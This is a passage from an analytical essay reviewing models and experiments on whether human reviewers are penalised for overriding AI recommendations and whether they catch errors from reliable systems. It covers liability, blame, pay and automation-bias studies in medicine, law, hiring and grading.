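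The equations allow more than one equilibrium, and which one occurs depends on what the manager expects. A strong track record could change those expectations. Once a manager believes that nobody outperforms the system, she is less likely to see an override as a sign of talent. The reputational reason to override may then disappear, leaving the penalty that McLaughlin and Spiess describe. In this way, both models could be right at different stages of a system's improvement.

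Weitzner's model cannot show whether safety would suffer at that point, because it assumes that each worker's accuracy is the same in every case. If managers expect everyone to accept the software's recommendations, a caseworker who knows about a custody dispute that the software missed may not speak up when she should. McLaughlin and Spiess allow for this kind of private information.

### What the evaluator sees and what the reviewer fears

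Weitzner notes that if only the worker could see the algorithm's forecast, her manager could not tell whether she had overridden it, so she would have no reputational reason to disagree with it. He doubts that firms could keep a promise to show the forecast only to the worker, because the people who maintain the algorithm need to see its output. Managers would also be tempted to look at it later to find out which workers were skilled.

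An employer that sees overrides but not their outcomes has to judge them by something other than accuracy. Reviewers then have a reason to override less often if the employer sees overrides as trouble, or more often if it sees them as diligence, but neither view gives them a reason to choose the right cases.

Reviewers may also fear different things. One who fears looking incompetent wants to avoid mistakes that are hers alone, most easily by accepting the system's recommendation, while one who fears looking replaceable does not want a record of always agreeing with it. *Attribution and Persuasion* (2024) notes that relying openly on AI may suggest either low ability or that the worker is easy to replace. In its model, decision-makers resist advice that contradicts their first opinion because they want to seem competent. Making the AI harder to interpret can then improve decisions by making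 its advice more persuasive.

*Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports an experiment in which workers switched to the AI's answer in 26.2% of cases when their reliance on it was visible, compared with 30.5% when it wasn't. The effect is in the direction Weitzner predicts, but modest.

A better track record could strengthen both the reviewer's fear of making a visible mistake and the fear of being replaced. Each override is more likely to be wrong, and a reviewer who always agrees with an excellent system is easier to do without. The fear of replacement should matter more to a contractor whose only job is to check the system's output than to a judge with a secure post, who would probably worry more about a visible mistake.

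### When the reviewer pays for the harm

The reviewer may also have to pay damages. Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, a working paper from the French research centre CRESE, ask how a user and a manufacturer should share liability for harm to a third party. In their medical example, the AI predicts whether a patient is ill and the doctor works out whether treatment would help. The more effort the doctor makes, the more likely she is to discover that it would not.

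The doctor can stop a treatment that the AI supports but cannot order one that it advises against, so all her overrides are towards caution. They are never wrong, because she stops a treatment only after learning that it cannot help the patient. The model therefore covers how hard she looks for a reason to override, but not wrong overrides or any penalty for them.

The value of extra effort to the reviewer is proportional to the product of her share of the liability, the probability she gives to the AI being wrong, the chance that treatment has no benefit, and the size of the harm. If she thinks the AI's error rate has fallen from 10% to 1%, extra effort is worth a tenth as much to her, so she makes less effort.

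A doctor can be right to check a more accurate AI less carefully. Obidzinski and Oytana show that if she judges the AI's accuracy correctly and is fully liable, she makes the socially optimal amount of effort. Under the same conditions, the manufacturer also chooses the optimal level of accuracy, because the doctor will pay more for a product that reduces her liability.

The result changes if she overestimates the AI. Suppose she believes it is right 99.5% of the time when the true figure is 99%. She then expects only half of its errors and values her own effort at half its true worth. With a system that is right 90% of the time, the same half-point mistake would make her underestimate the number of errors by only one in twenty. Overconfidence in the AI therefore tends to reduce her effort more when the system is very reliable.

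Making the manufacturer share the liability can help, but it has conflicting effects on the doctor's effort. She has less to lose, which reduces her effort. The manufacturer may also build a less accurate system, which increases it. Which effect is larger depends partly on how quickly her trust rises when the system improves, and a court or legislature would have trouble measuring that.

Obidzinski and Oytana assume that the reviewer buys the AI herself and can afford to pay the damages. In a hospital, the doctor who checks the AI's result may have had no say in buying the system, and her employer may pay the damages. Her incentives then depend on how the hospital treats her afterwards.

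Reviewers can have reasons other than liability to put in less effort. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), even a reviewer who knows the AI's exact accuracy accepts its advice when the expected improvement from working out her own answer is not worth the effort. The paper proposes a bonus for independent decisions to compensate for that effort.

### Who should have the final say

If people make less effort when a system is good, an organisation might leave them in charge to keep them interested. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) examine this possibility in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. In their model, an organisation must choose a project. With some probability, the AI finds the project that is best for the organisation, and otherwise it finds nothing. A person can also investigate, but she has her own favourite. Whoever has authority chooses the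 project they found, or takes the other's suggestion if they found none.

The person works harder when she has authority, because her findings then count even if the AI has an answer. Without authority, her findings count only if the AI has no answer. In both cases she works less as the AI improves.

Suppose the AI succeeds 90% of the time and the person gets half as much from its choice as from her own. With the simplest cost of effort in the paper, she finds her preferred project 55% of the time with authority and 10% without it. If her choice is worth 95% as much to the organisation as the AI's, the organisation gets about 93% of the maximum value by leaving her in charge and 91% by letting the AI decide. If her choice is worth 80% as much, the figures are about 85% and 91%, so the AI should decide.

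The case for human authority weakens as the AI improves. Athey and colleagues show that the AI should always have authority once its chance of success is at least as high as the ratio of the value of the person's choice to the value of the AI's. If the AI succeeds 99% of the time, an organisation could gain by leaving the person in charge only if it valued the person's choices at more than 99% of the AI's.

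They also find that an organisation may prefer a worse AI to a better one, because a better AI can reduce the person's effort by enough to outweigh the improvement. Their numerical example is rather extreme, since a person working without the AI would always find an answer. In general, the result requires the person's effort to fall sharply as the AI improves and her interests to be close enough to the organisation's.

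This leads to four types of AI. An organisation wants to improve "replacement AI", which makes the decisions, and "augmentation AI", which helps a person make them. It deliberately keeps "unreliable AI" worse than it could be so that people keep working. "Antagonistic AI" favours options the person dislikes, which gives them a reason to investigate alternatives.

Athey gives an example of the last type in an article by Miller (2020) for Stanford's business school. If a hiring manager prefers people who look like him, an unbiased AI may motivate him to read every application so that he can argue for his favourites. His extra effort would work against the organisation's aim of reducing bias.

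In the basic version of the model, the person has no mistaken recommendations to catch, because the AI either finds the best project or reports that it found nothing. The model also assumes that she can use her authority without being punished. If she expects to be punished for overruling the AI, she has less to gain from investigating, even though the final decision is formally hers. An organisation that gives her authority so that she stays attentive could therefore lose that benefit by penalising her overrides.

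## Experiments on who is blamed, sued or paid less

The models make different predictions about whether a reviewer is judged more harshly for a mistake she made by overriding the system or by following it. An experiment can test this by keeping her mistake and the harm the same and changing only what the system advised. If people judge her more harshly when she overrode the advice, the difference is the penalty for overriding, and if they judge her more harshly when she followed it, the difference is the penalty for relying on the system. Some experiments have found the first result, some the second, and some neither.

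### Smaller bonuses for overriding

The result that best fits the claim comes from a laboratory experiment by Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam, of the Frankfurt School of Finance and Management and ESMT Berlin. A decision-maker received a recommendation from an algorithm and could follow it or use her own judgement. A manager then set her bonus. Some managers saw all the recommendations, while others saw one or none. According to a press release on ResponseSource, managers paid smaller bonuses to people who departed from the advice, even when those people had known better and got a better result. The decision-makers then tended to follow the algorithm and ignore what they knew.

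A manager who cuts a reviewer's bonus for overriding the system, whatever the outcome, discourages every override, much as Allegheny's paperwork does. The reviewer may then let through even an error she is sure about.

*Delegating Decisions and Blame to Humans and Machines* (Cambridge Judge Business School, 2024), a talk announcement for Kremer on what appears to be the same experiment, adds that managers blamed people for overrides even though they knew that overrides tended to serve the managers' own interests. The theory behind the experiment is that managers press staff to follow an algorithm but still blame them if the decision goes wrong, and that staff then follow its advice partly to protect themselves.

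These claims deserve little weight for now. The only public accounts appear to be the announcement, the press release and articles such as Workplace Journal's *Research shows workers punished for ignoring AI recommendations, even when correct*, and none gives the number of participants or the size of the cuts. The circumstances in which managers imposed the penalty are also somewhat unclear. Gaskell's blog post *Managers Punish Employees For Not Using Gen AI To Make Decisions*, apparently about the same research, reports that managers were especially likely to penalise an override if the decision ended badly. If most of the penalty followed bad outcomes, the experiment would mainly support McLaughlin and Spiess's assumption, and would be much weaker evidence that reviewers are penalised for overriding the system when they are right.

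*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022), a published experiment on handing a task over entirely, found that decision-makers avoided punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than by delegating to another person. In an earlier version of the paper (2021), evaluators could raise or cut the decision-maker's pay by up to 40 units of the experiment's currency. They set separate amounts for success and failure, both when the decision-maker did the task herself and when she delegated it, before they knew which of the four cases applied.

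Delegating to a machine therefore seems to protect people from blame better than delegating to a colleague. But delegating a task is different from reviewing and approving an output. The comparison is also only between two ways of delegating, so it does not show that people are blamed less for relying on a machine than for relying on themselves.

### Going against advice about a dose

Legal scholars had warned that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following AI advice that departed from standard treatment. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this in March 2020 on a representative sample of about 2,000 American adults.

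Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an approved AI system to advise on chemotherapy. The system recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or a non-standard 4,500 mg. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and whichever dose she gave harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. A higher rating means less risk of liability. The researchers excluded about a third of the participants, mostly for failing comprehension checks, which left 1,356.

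In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment to test whether the pattern depended on the legal system. After exclusions, their sample had 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. In the United States, a jury of laypeople usually decides whether a doctor was negligent. German judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, so the German physicians stood in for those experts.

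The table groups the ratings by the dose that the patient received.

| Who judged | Standard dose, as advised | Standard dose, against advice | High dose, as advised | High dose, against advice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| American adults, 2020 (Tobia and colleagues) | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| American adults, 2023 (Tacconelli and colleagues) | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 (Tacconelli and colleagues) | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
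| German adults, 2023 (Tacconelli and colleagues) | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

The published article gives the German physicians' rating for the advised high dose as 60.07, which is a misprint. A rating of 6.07 fits the differences reported elsewhere in the article.

For the same dose and the same harm, the doctor always got a lower rating if the software had recommended the other dose. In 2020, American adults took off 1.22 points for this, whichever dose she gave. That was nearly twice the 0.68 points they took off for departing from standard treatment by giving five times the standard dose.

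By 2023, the American penalty for disagreement had fallen to 0.42 points, about a third of its earlier size. The drop is too large to attribute to chance, but it may partly reflect a change in who took part, because the researchers excluded nearly half of the American participants in the later experiment. Even so, the result goes against Tobia and colleagues' prediction that the legal incentive to accept AI advice would become stronger as the technology became more common.

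The German results are less consistent. Physicians took off 0.76 points for giving the high dose against advice but only 0.24 for giving the standard dose against advice, and the smaller penalty was not statistically significant. German adults took off 0.07 points for the high dose and 0.30 for the standard dose, and only the larger penalty was significant. The estimates for physicians are rather imprecise because only 248 took part, all from four university hospitals.

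### What the doctor can do about it

A doctor cannot choose what the software recommends, only whether to follow it. When the software recommended the standard dose, rejecting that advice lowered the doctor's rating by 1.90 points in 2020 and by 0.5 to 0.7 points in the later samples. This is unsurprising, because she went against both the software and normal practice.

When software recommended five times the standard dose, a doctor who ignored it and gave the normal treatment was judged no more favorably than one who followed it. In 2020, people rated her 0.54 points lower for rejecting the high dose than for accepting it. In the three later samples, the researchers found the two choices statistically equivalent, although their generous margin allowed for a difference of up to half a standard deviation.

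If the standard dose counts as the cautious choice, this agrees with McLaughlin and Spiess's expectation that people are penalised less for overriding towards caution than towards risk. However, overriding towards caution gave the doctor no clear advantage over following the software.

All these ratings assume that the patient came to harm. A doctor who correctly rejects dangerous advice will usually have no injured patient who could sue. Tobia and colleagues similarly write that a doctor who is very confident that the advice will cause harm should let that outweigh any legal protection from following it. The participants also decided alone and without expert testimony, whereas a real jury would hear from experts on both sides and deliberate.

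### Missing what the AI found

The doctor in the dose experiments made an active choice about treatment. A radiologist may instead be blamed for missing something, which can happen without any AI. To measure how much blame the override adds, we have to separate it from the blame she would have received anyway.

Michael Bernstein and colleagues ran a 2025 experiment in which more than 1,300 adults acted as jurors. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes two cases. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a missed abnormality in the chest delayed treatment and the patient died. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One version didn't mention AI, while the others varied whether the AI had found the abnormality, and some included its error rates.

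In the brain-bleed case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had no AI and missed the bleed. When the AI had found the bleed and the radiologist disagreed, nearly 75% did. The override therefore added roughly 18 percentage points, but most of the people who held her liable would probably have done so for the miss alone.

When the AI also missed the bleed, half of the participants sided with the patient, about six percentage points lower than without AI. With fewer than 300 people reading each version, a gap that small could easily be due to chance. The experiment's evidence that contradicting a correct AI hurts a radiologist's position is therefore much stronger than its evidence that agreeing with a mistaken AI helps.

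Telling participants how often the AI was wrong made them more lenient toward the radiologist. When the AI had also missed the bleed, half of the participants sided with the patient. Only a third did when told the AI's false omission rate, which is the share of its all-clear results that are wrong. Bernstein said that knowing the AI was imperfect also made people more sympathetic to radiologists who contradicted it. He suspects that people otherwise tend to think of AI as magic.

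But the effect of disclosure probably depends on the error rate itself. If half of an AI's flags are false alarms, a radiologist who dismissed one has a reasonable defence. If only one flag in a thousand is false, the patient's lawyer could use that rate against the radiologist. The experiment compared knowing an error rate with not knowing it, so it did not test the effect of a better record.

### Reading the scan twice

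Bernstein and colleagues then tested whether a radiologist could protect herself by changing how she worked. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. The 282 participants considered the brain-bleed case again. In both versions of the case, the AI correctly flagged the scan, but the radiologist concluded that there was no bleed.

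In one version, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, she read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. Nearly 75% of participants thought she had failed in her duty of care when she read the scan once, compared with 53% when she read it twice. Because there were so few participants, the true difference could plausibly be between about 11 and 33 points, but even 11 points would matter to a radiologist.

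People blame a radiologist less if she reads the scan twice, even though she gets it wrong both times. Perhaps the first reading shows that she did her own work before she rejected the AI's. The experiment did not test this explanation, and it changed both the number of readings and whether the first came before the AI's result. A radiologist who read the scan twice after seeing the AI's result might not be blamed less. Reading every scan twice also takes time, which may use up much of the savings the hospital hoped to get from AI.

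### Putting the liability rates into the threshold

Bernstein's figures can illustrate the formula a/(a+b), where a is the penalty for a wrong override and b is the penalty for a wrong acceptance. The radiologist who wrongly dismissed the AI's flag lost with about 75% of participants, and the one who wrongly accepted its all-clear lost with 50%. If we use these as a and b, the threshold is

75 / (75 + 50) = 60%.

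So a radiologist who cared only about these lawsuits would override the AI when she thought it more than 60% likely to be wrong, rather than 50% if the penalties were equal. By this measure, the accountability asymmetry is modest, much smaller than the fourfold difference in blame that raised the threshold to 80% in the earlier example. Using the figure for reading twice would lower the threshold to 53/(53+50), or about 51%, although this combines results from two experiments with slightly different questions.

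The calculation has a serious flaw, because no radiologist faces this choice. When the AI flags a scan, she can miss a bleed by wrongly dismissing the flag, or order an unnecessary follow-up by wrongly accepting it. When the AI clears a scan, she runs the same two risks, the first by wrongly accepting the all-clear and the second by wrongly overriding it. The experiment measured liability for the missed bleeds but not for the unnecessary follow-ups.

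Suppose, purely for illustration, that 5% of jurors would find against a radiologist for a needless follow-up. Her thresholds would then be very different for the two recommendations:

| What the AI reported | Penalty for a wrong override | Penalty for a wrong acceptance | Threshold for overriding |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A bleed | 75 | 5 | 94% |
| No bleed | 5 | 50 | 9% |

She would have to be almost certain before dismissing a flag, but a mild suspicion would be enough to override an all-clear. Fear of a lawsuit would therefore mostly make her order too many scans, which is expensive and unpleasant for patients. The claim predicts a different failure, in which a frightened reviewer lets a dangerous error through. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both studies, describes the same pressure in Penn State's account: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He says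 that patients then face extra tests and anxiety.

The percentages are also only a rough measure of the penalty. Even if 75% of individual jurors would find a radiologist liable, the radiologist does not have a 75% chance of losing, because jurors deliberate and most cases settle. The percentages also apply only after a patient has been harmed and has sued. The dose experiments cannot provide better values for a and b, because their seven-point scale of reasonableness has no point for zero blame.

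### A judge who releases a drunk driver

Experiments about a hypothetical judge found no reliable asymmetry in how accountable people held her. Two American samples, totaling 2,765 people, read a story in which the judge gives probation to a man convicted of repeated drunk driving. He then drives drunk again and kills a pedestrian. In some versions the judge decides alone. In others an algorithm, a probation officer or both advise her either to grant probation or to send the man to prison.

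People blamed the judge slightly more when she had advice from the algorithm than when she decided alone, whether or not she followed it. The increase was 9% of the length of the blame scale when she agreed with the algorithm and 6% when she disagreed, but the difference between these increases was not statistically significant. A probation officer's advice had much the same effect. Before analysing the data, the researchers had registered their prediction that people would blame the judge less if she followed the algorithm and more if she ignored it.

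People blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they did not blame the judge any less. The effects were small and did not affect whether people would vote for her.

The researchers repeated the main comparisons in March 2022 with another 1,423 people. They found smaller effects in the same direction, and none of the average effects was statistically significant. An extra penalty as large as the one in the radiology experiment should have shown up in samples of this size. A judge who fears public blame seems to risk about as much of it by wrongly disagreeing with the algorithm as by wrongly agreeing with it.

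When the judge had disagreed with the algorithm, participants who trusted experts most blamed her about a third more than those who trusted experts least. Only the most trusting, a minority of the sample, blamed her more than they would have if she had decided alone. A judge whose superiors all strongly trust expert tools might therefore face a penalty that doesn't appear in the average response from a survey of the general public.

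Some people also thought that a judge who agreed with the algorithm had failed to use her own judgement. One participant pointed out that judges "hold the office". In the researchers' statistical analysis, this view accounted for about two-thirds of the extra blame judges received for agreeing, but the researchers warned that the finding was not very robust. The extra blame itself was also too small to be statistically significant in that sample.

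Every version of the story ended with a death after a release, so the experiments could not measure the blame for jailing a man who would have stayed sober. The judge can avoid blame for the death by sending the man to prison, whatever the algorithm recommends. This fits what Green reports, that American judges tend to detain defendants whom a tool would release.

### When agreeing with the AI looks bad

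A reviewer may also be penalised for accepting an AI's answers too often. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, David Almog describes a field experiment with 450 freelancers on Upwork, an online labour market. They sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as bears and bicycles. After each answer they saw the AI's and could switch if it differed. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time.

A human resources specialist scored the workers, and those scores affected who got a second job at twice the pay. The specialist saw every worker's final accuracy and, for some workers, also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew that the specialist was supposed to consider only how accurate they would be at the same task with the same AI.

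Workers whose switches were visible relied on the AI less, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They were no better at choosing when to override it. Copying the AI every time would have given 85% accuracy. Assuring the specialist that the workers had good records on Upwork, and telling the workers about this, did not help.

Their fear had some basis. Almog later asked returning workers to rate other workers' profiles, which showed both accuracy and reliance on the AI. He paid the raters partly according to the accuracy of the worker he then paired them with, so they had no financial reason to consider anything else. But they lowered a worker's rating slightly more for adopting three extra AI recommendations than for giving one wrong answer. Since the profiles already showed accuracy, the raters were penalizing workers for agreeing with the AI, whether or not it had been right.

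The workers seemed most concerned about appearing to lack confidence. Almog let them choose one quality for the firm to emphasise in its public feedback. When they learned that the feedback would also show whether they had used the AI more than average, the share who chose confidence in their own judgement more than doubled.

Doctors may face the same problem among themselves, although a radiologist has much more at stake than a worker labelling pictures of bears. *Barriers to AI Adoption* cites an experiment by Yang and colleagues (2025) in which physicians thought that peers who relied on generative AI had weaker clinical skills. A doctor could therefore lose her colleagues' respect for following the AI, even if ignoring it would put her at risk of losing a lawsuit.

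### Why the experiments disagree

Participants held the doctor's disagreement with the software against her, but did not reliably do the same to the judge. This difference is probably not due to who the participants were. Tobia and colleagues recruited ordinary Americans through the survey company Lucid in 2020, and two of the three samples in the study of the judge also came from Lucid.

One possible reason is that the two groups answered different questions. The people assessing the doctor had to decide whether a reasonable physician could have done the same. If a hospital routinely uses an approved system, the system's advice is some evidence of what a reasonable physician would do. The people assessing the judge were asked how much they blamed her, and many people think a judge should make up her own mind.

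The type of advice may also affect how much people are blamed. An AI that flags a bleed points to something already on the scan, which the radiologist could have seen if she had looked properly. A risk score gives the chance of something that has not happened yet, so a judge who releases a man with a 30% risk of reoffending has not misread anything, even if the man does reoffend. No experiment has tested this explanation by giving the same participants both kinds of case.

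The direction of the override cannot explain the difference between the radiologist and the judge. Both ignored a warning and chose the riskier action, but only the radiologist was clearly penalised. Direction may still matter in practice, because these experiments hardly examined overrides towards caution. The exception is the doctor who rejected the high dose, and she was penalised little or not at all. If overrides towards caution generally bring little penalty, a reviewer whose job is to stop dangerous actions has less to fear than the claim suggests.

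How people judge a reviewer also depends on how much of her work they see. A juror sees one case, which reached court because it went wrong. The freelancers' evaluators saw a summary of 50 answers, in which no single mistake stood out. Overriding may therefore make a reviewer look better to someone who examines her whole record, but worse to someone who examines only the one override that ended in disaster.

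In the experiments on liability and on the judge, the reviewer was always wrong to override the system, so these experiments measure the penalty for a bad override. The claim depends on that penalty, because a reviewer who cannot be certain has to consider what will happen if she is mistaken. But the two sets of results provide no evidence that people punish a reviewer for an override that prevented harm. The only support for that more disturbing possibility comes from the bonus experiment by Kremer and his colleagues, which is also the only one of these experiments without published figures.

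### Whether a better record makes an override more costly

According to their published accounts, none of these experiments varied how long the system had been in use or how accurate it had been. In every version of the dose experiments, the AI had regulatory approval and was in routine use. Almog kept the AI's accuracy at 85% in every group. He varied what the evaluator knew about the workers, namely how often they had switched to the AI's answer and, in one group, that they had good records on Upwork. Bernstein's disclosure of error rates comes closest, but it does not show what would happen if the rate were lower.

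The claim requires the penalty for overriding to stay large, or grow, as the system improves, so showing that a penalty exists is not enough. The smaller American penalty in the second dose experiment may be a slight reason for doubt, since people had presumably become more familiar with AI by 2023. But familiarity is a poor substitute for a track record, because people also become familiar with AI by hearing about its mistakes.

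Researchers could easily adapt the brain-bleed case by telling different groups that one in ten, one in a hundred or one in a thousand of the AI's flags was false, and by including radiologists who ordered needless follow-ups as well as those who missed bleeds. Jurors might find it reckless to dismiss a flag from an AI that is almost never wrong. They might also excuse a radiologist who trusted its all-clear, which would raise the threshold for overriding still further. Or they might blame her more for missing one of the AI's rare mistakes, because she was there to catch them.

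## Experiments on whether reviewers catch the errors of a reliable system

A reviewer may let an error through because she fears blame for overriding the system, or because she never noticed the error. In the second case, protecting her from blame would help only if it made her look harder. If a system's good record makes reviewers check less carefully, they could catch fewer errors even in a workplace where nobody punishes overrides. Experimenters can study this directly because they know the right answers and control when the system is wrong.

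### Missing what the machine misses

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka compared students who flew a simulated aircraft with an automated monitor to students who flew without one. The 80 students had to keep a symbol on a moving target while responding to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. For half of them, the monitor announced events and recommended responses, but it failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for another six. The students knew that the monitor could fail and that the gauges were always right.

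On average, students with the monitor missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Those with the monitor also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none of them.

Participants guessed on average that the monitor announced 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%, so their mistakes didn't come from overrating it. Apparently people can rely on a machine to watch for events even when they underestimate its reliability.

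Even so, the students with the monitor did better overall, giving 88.7 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.7 for those without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events that the monitor handled correctly and about six fewer on the other 12. The monitor was therefore worth having unless a mistake on one of those 12 events did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a mistake on one of the 88.

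These results show what happens when people get an automated aid. The claim is about what happens when the aid gets better.

### Good AI and bad AI

The best-known experiment on this question is in Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, which starts from a model of a recruiter who receives an AI's assessment of each candidate. She can rely on the assessment, or she can make the effort to examine the application and learn for certain whether the candidate is good. She examines an application only if the assessment leaves her unsure enough. If the effort cancels out a fifth of the value of a right decision, she examines the application when the candidate's chance of being good is between 20% and 80%.

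A better AI leaves fewer candidates in that range, so she examines fewer applications and misses a larger share of the remaining errors. The table shows the results of the model's formulas for this example, assuming half the candidates are good.

| AI's error rate | Applications she examines | Catch rate | Errors left after review |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 35% | 90% | 96% | 1.4% |
| 18% | 39% | 76% | 4.3% |
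| 6% | 12% | 64% | 2.2% |
| 1.6% | 3% | 59% | 0.6% |

Cutting the AI's error rate from 35% to 18% triples the number of errors that reviewers miss. Below 18%, the number of missed errors falls because the AI makes so few, even though reviewers catch a shrinking share of them. The worst results come from a moderately good system, much as older work on the control problem suggested.

The model assumes that a recruiter who makes the effort to examine an application always judges it correctly. Under that assumption, a recruiter who underrates the AI makes better decisions than one who rates it accurately, because she examines more applications and never replaces a correct output with a wrong one. The experiment showed that real recruiters do make that mistake.

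Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 applications each for a job that required mathematical ability. He built the applications from an OECD survey that had tested adults' numeracy, so he knew which candidates were above the required level. Some recruiters had no AI. The others had an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or always, and their instructions included its accuracy, with the perfect AI described as "almost always correct". The recruiters practised on the first 12 applications, with feedback on each decision, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

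The table shows the results for the remaining 32 applications, adjusted for the recruiters' characteristics and excluding 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The last row combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
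| Right decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy score, including confidence | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |

The evidence for the paper's main finding, that recruiters did better with the 75% AI than with the 85% AI, is fairly weak. The share of right decisions differed by only one percentage point, which could easily be chance, and the difference in the score that includes confidence was borderline statistically significant.

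The evidence on time is much stronger. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, who spent about as long as recruiters with no AI. So, at least by this measure, the worse AI made recruiters work harder, while the better one did not reduce their effort. The number of sections recruiters opened in each application, the other measure of effort, did not differ clearly between the groups.

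Taken at face value, the averages also imply that recruiters overrode about half of the 85% accurate AI's errors and 95% of the 75% accurate AI's. The second figure is hard to believe, because recruiters were right only 72% of the time on their own. A recruiter who completely ignored the 75% accurate AI, and whose mistakes were unrelated to its mistakes, would still have agreed with it about 61% of the time, so the reported agreement rate of 53% is strangely low. Recruiters may well have caught a smaller share of the better AI's errors, but these figures are a poor basis for estimating how much smaller.

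Recruiters lost more accuracy by overriding the AI than by not paying attention. Those who used the 85%-accurate AI were right 74% of the time, so the company would have made fewer mistakes by following the AI automatically. Those with the perfect AI overrode 15% of its recommendations, and every override was a mistake. Algorithm aversion predicts such overriding, which happened even though the recruiters had been told in the instructions that the AI was right in more than 99% of cases.

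Experienced recruiters were more inclined to override the AI. The AI with 75% accuracy raised the share of right decisions by 3.1 percentage points among recruiters who reported considerable experience and by 0.4 points among the rest. With the perfect AI, the less experienced gained more (16.8 points, compared with 10.9 for the experienced). The less experienced group had only 49 recruiters, divided among four conditions, so these differences are uncertain, but they fit the view that willingness to override helps with a poor system and hurts with an excellent one.

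### When the record no longer describes the system

In that experiment, each AI performed as described. A more dangerous case is a system that deserved its good reputation but then broke, perhaps because of a software fault or a change in the patients it is used on. Two experiments from 2026 extend the earlier work, and one tested this case with doctors.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI's recommendations. The paper calls all of them physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. All the participants read that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. The researchers scripted its recommendations to be right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of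 the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, they also paired each sound with the visual display of a different recording, as a further sign of a malfunction.

In the first block, the physicians were right 81% of the time, nine percentage points below what they would have scored by copying the AI. They must have overridden nearly a tenth of the AI's correct outputs if none of them caught its single error, and about a fifth if all of them did.

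As the AI got worse, the physicians outperformed it but did worse than they would have without it. In the final block, every recommendation was wrong and the physicians were right 58% of the time, so they caught 58% of the errors. Random guessing would have caught 50%.

Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether anything about it had changed, the number rose to 18.

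### Judging first

The experiment showed no sign of benefit from having reviewers reach their own conclusion before seeing the machine's, which is a common suggestion. Half of the physicians did this for every recording and could then revise their answer. The researchers had predicted that this group would catch more errors, but in the final block it was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the physicians who saw the recommendation first. With 24 people in each group, that gap could be due to chance.

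The physicians who judged first went wrong by giving up correct answers when the AI disagreed. Their initial answers remained about as accurate as before, so they had not become worse at listening, and tiredness is an unlikely explanation. Their confidence in their own judgement began to fall before their trust in the AI did, and Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's reported 96% accuracy led the physicians to doubt themselves.

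Such self-doubt can be reasonable. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time and believes the AI is right 96% of the time. If they make mistakes independently and she has no other evidence, the AI will be right in about six out of seven of their disagreements, so she should usually defer to it. But if she defers every time, she may never discover that the AI has failed.

Frequent disagreement between the doctor and the AI is the warning sign. This doctor would expect to disagree with a working AI about 22% of the time, and with one that is always wrong 80% of the time. One doctor may not notice the increase during a busy session, but a hospital that counted disagreements across all its doctors would. Schlicker and colleagues likewise think that hospitals and developers are better placed than individual doctors to detect a malfunction. Judging first could therefore be useful even if it doesn't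 improve the final answers, because it records what the doctor thought before the AI influenced her.

It may also protect her legally, as the mock-juror experiment on reading a scan twice suggested, even if it makes her no more accurate.

Everyone in the experiment read the same description of the AI, so the experiment cannot show that a better record makes malfunctions harder to notice. Physicians told that the AI was 80% accurate might have overridden it more readily, or they might have doubted themselves just as much.

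### Errors in plain view

Doctors can be unsure about a heart murmur, but the other 2026 experiment used a task with almost no uncertainty. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise with five answers, each already labelled correct or incorrect, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw four correct answers, which deserved an 8, and others saw one, which deserved a 2. The researchers randomly attributed the proposed grade to a colleague or to an AI system, and each teacher then chose a final grade.

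When the proposed grade was too harsh, teachers' final grades were about 1.4 points away from the fair grade if the proposal came from a colleague and 1.6 points away if it came from the AI. The gap was 0.20 points (about 14%) larger with the AI, or 0.30 points (22%) larger after adjustment for the teachers' characteristics.

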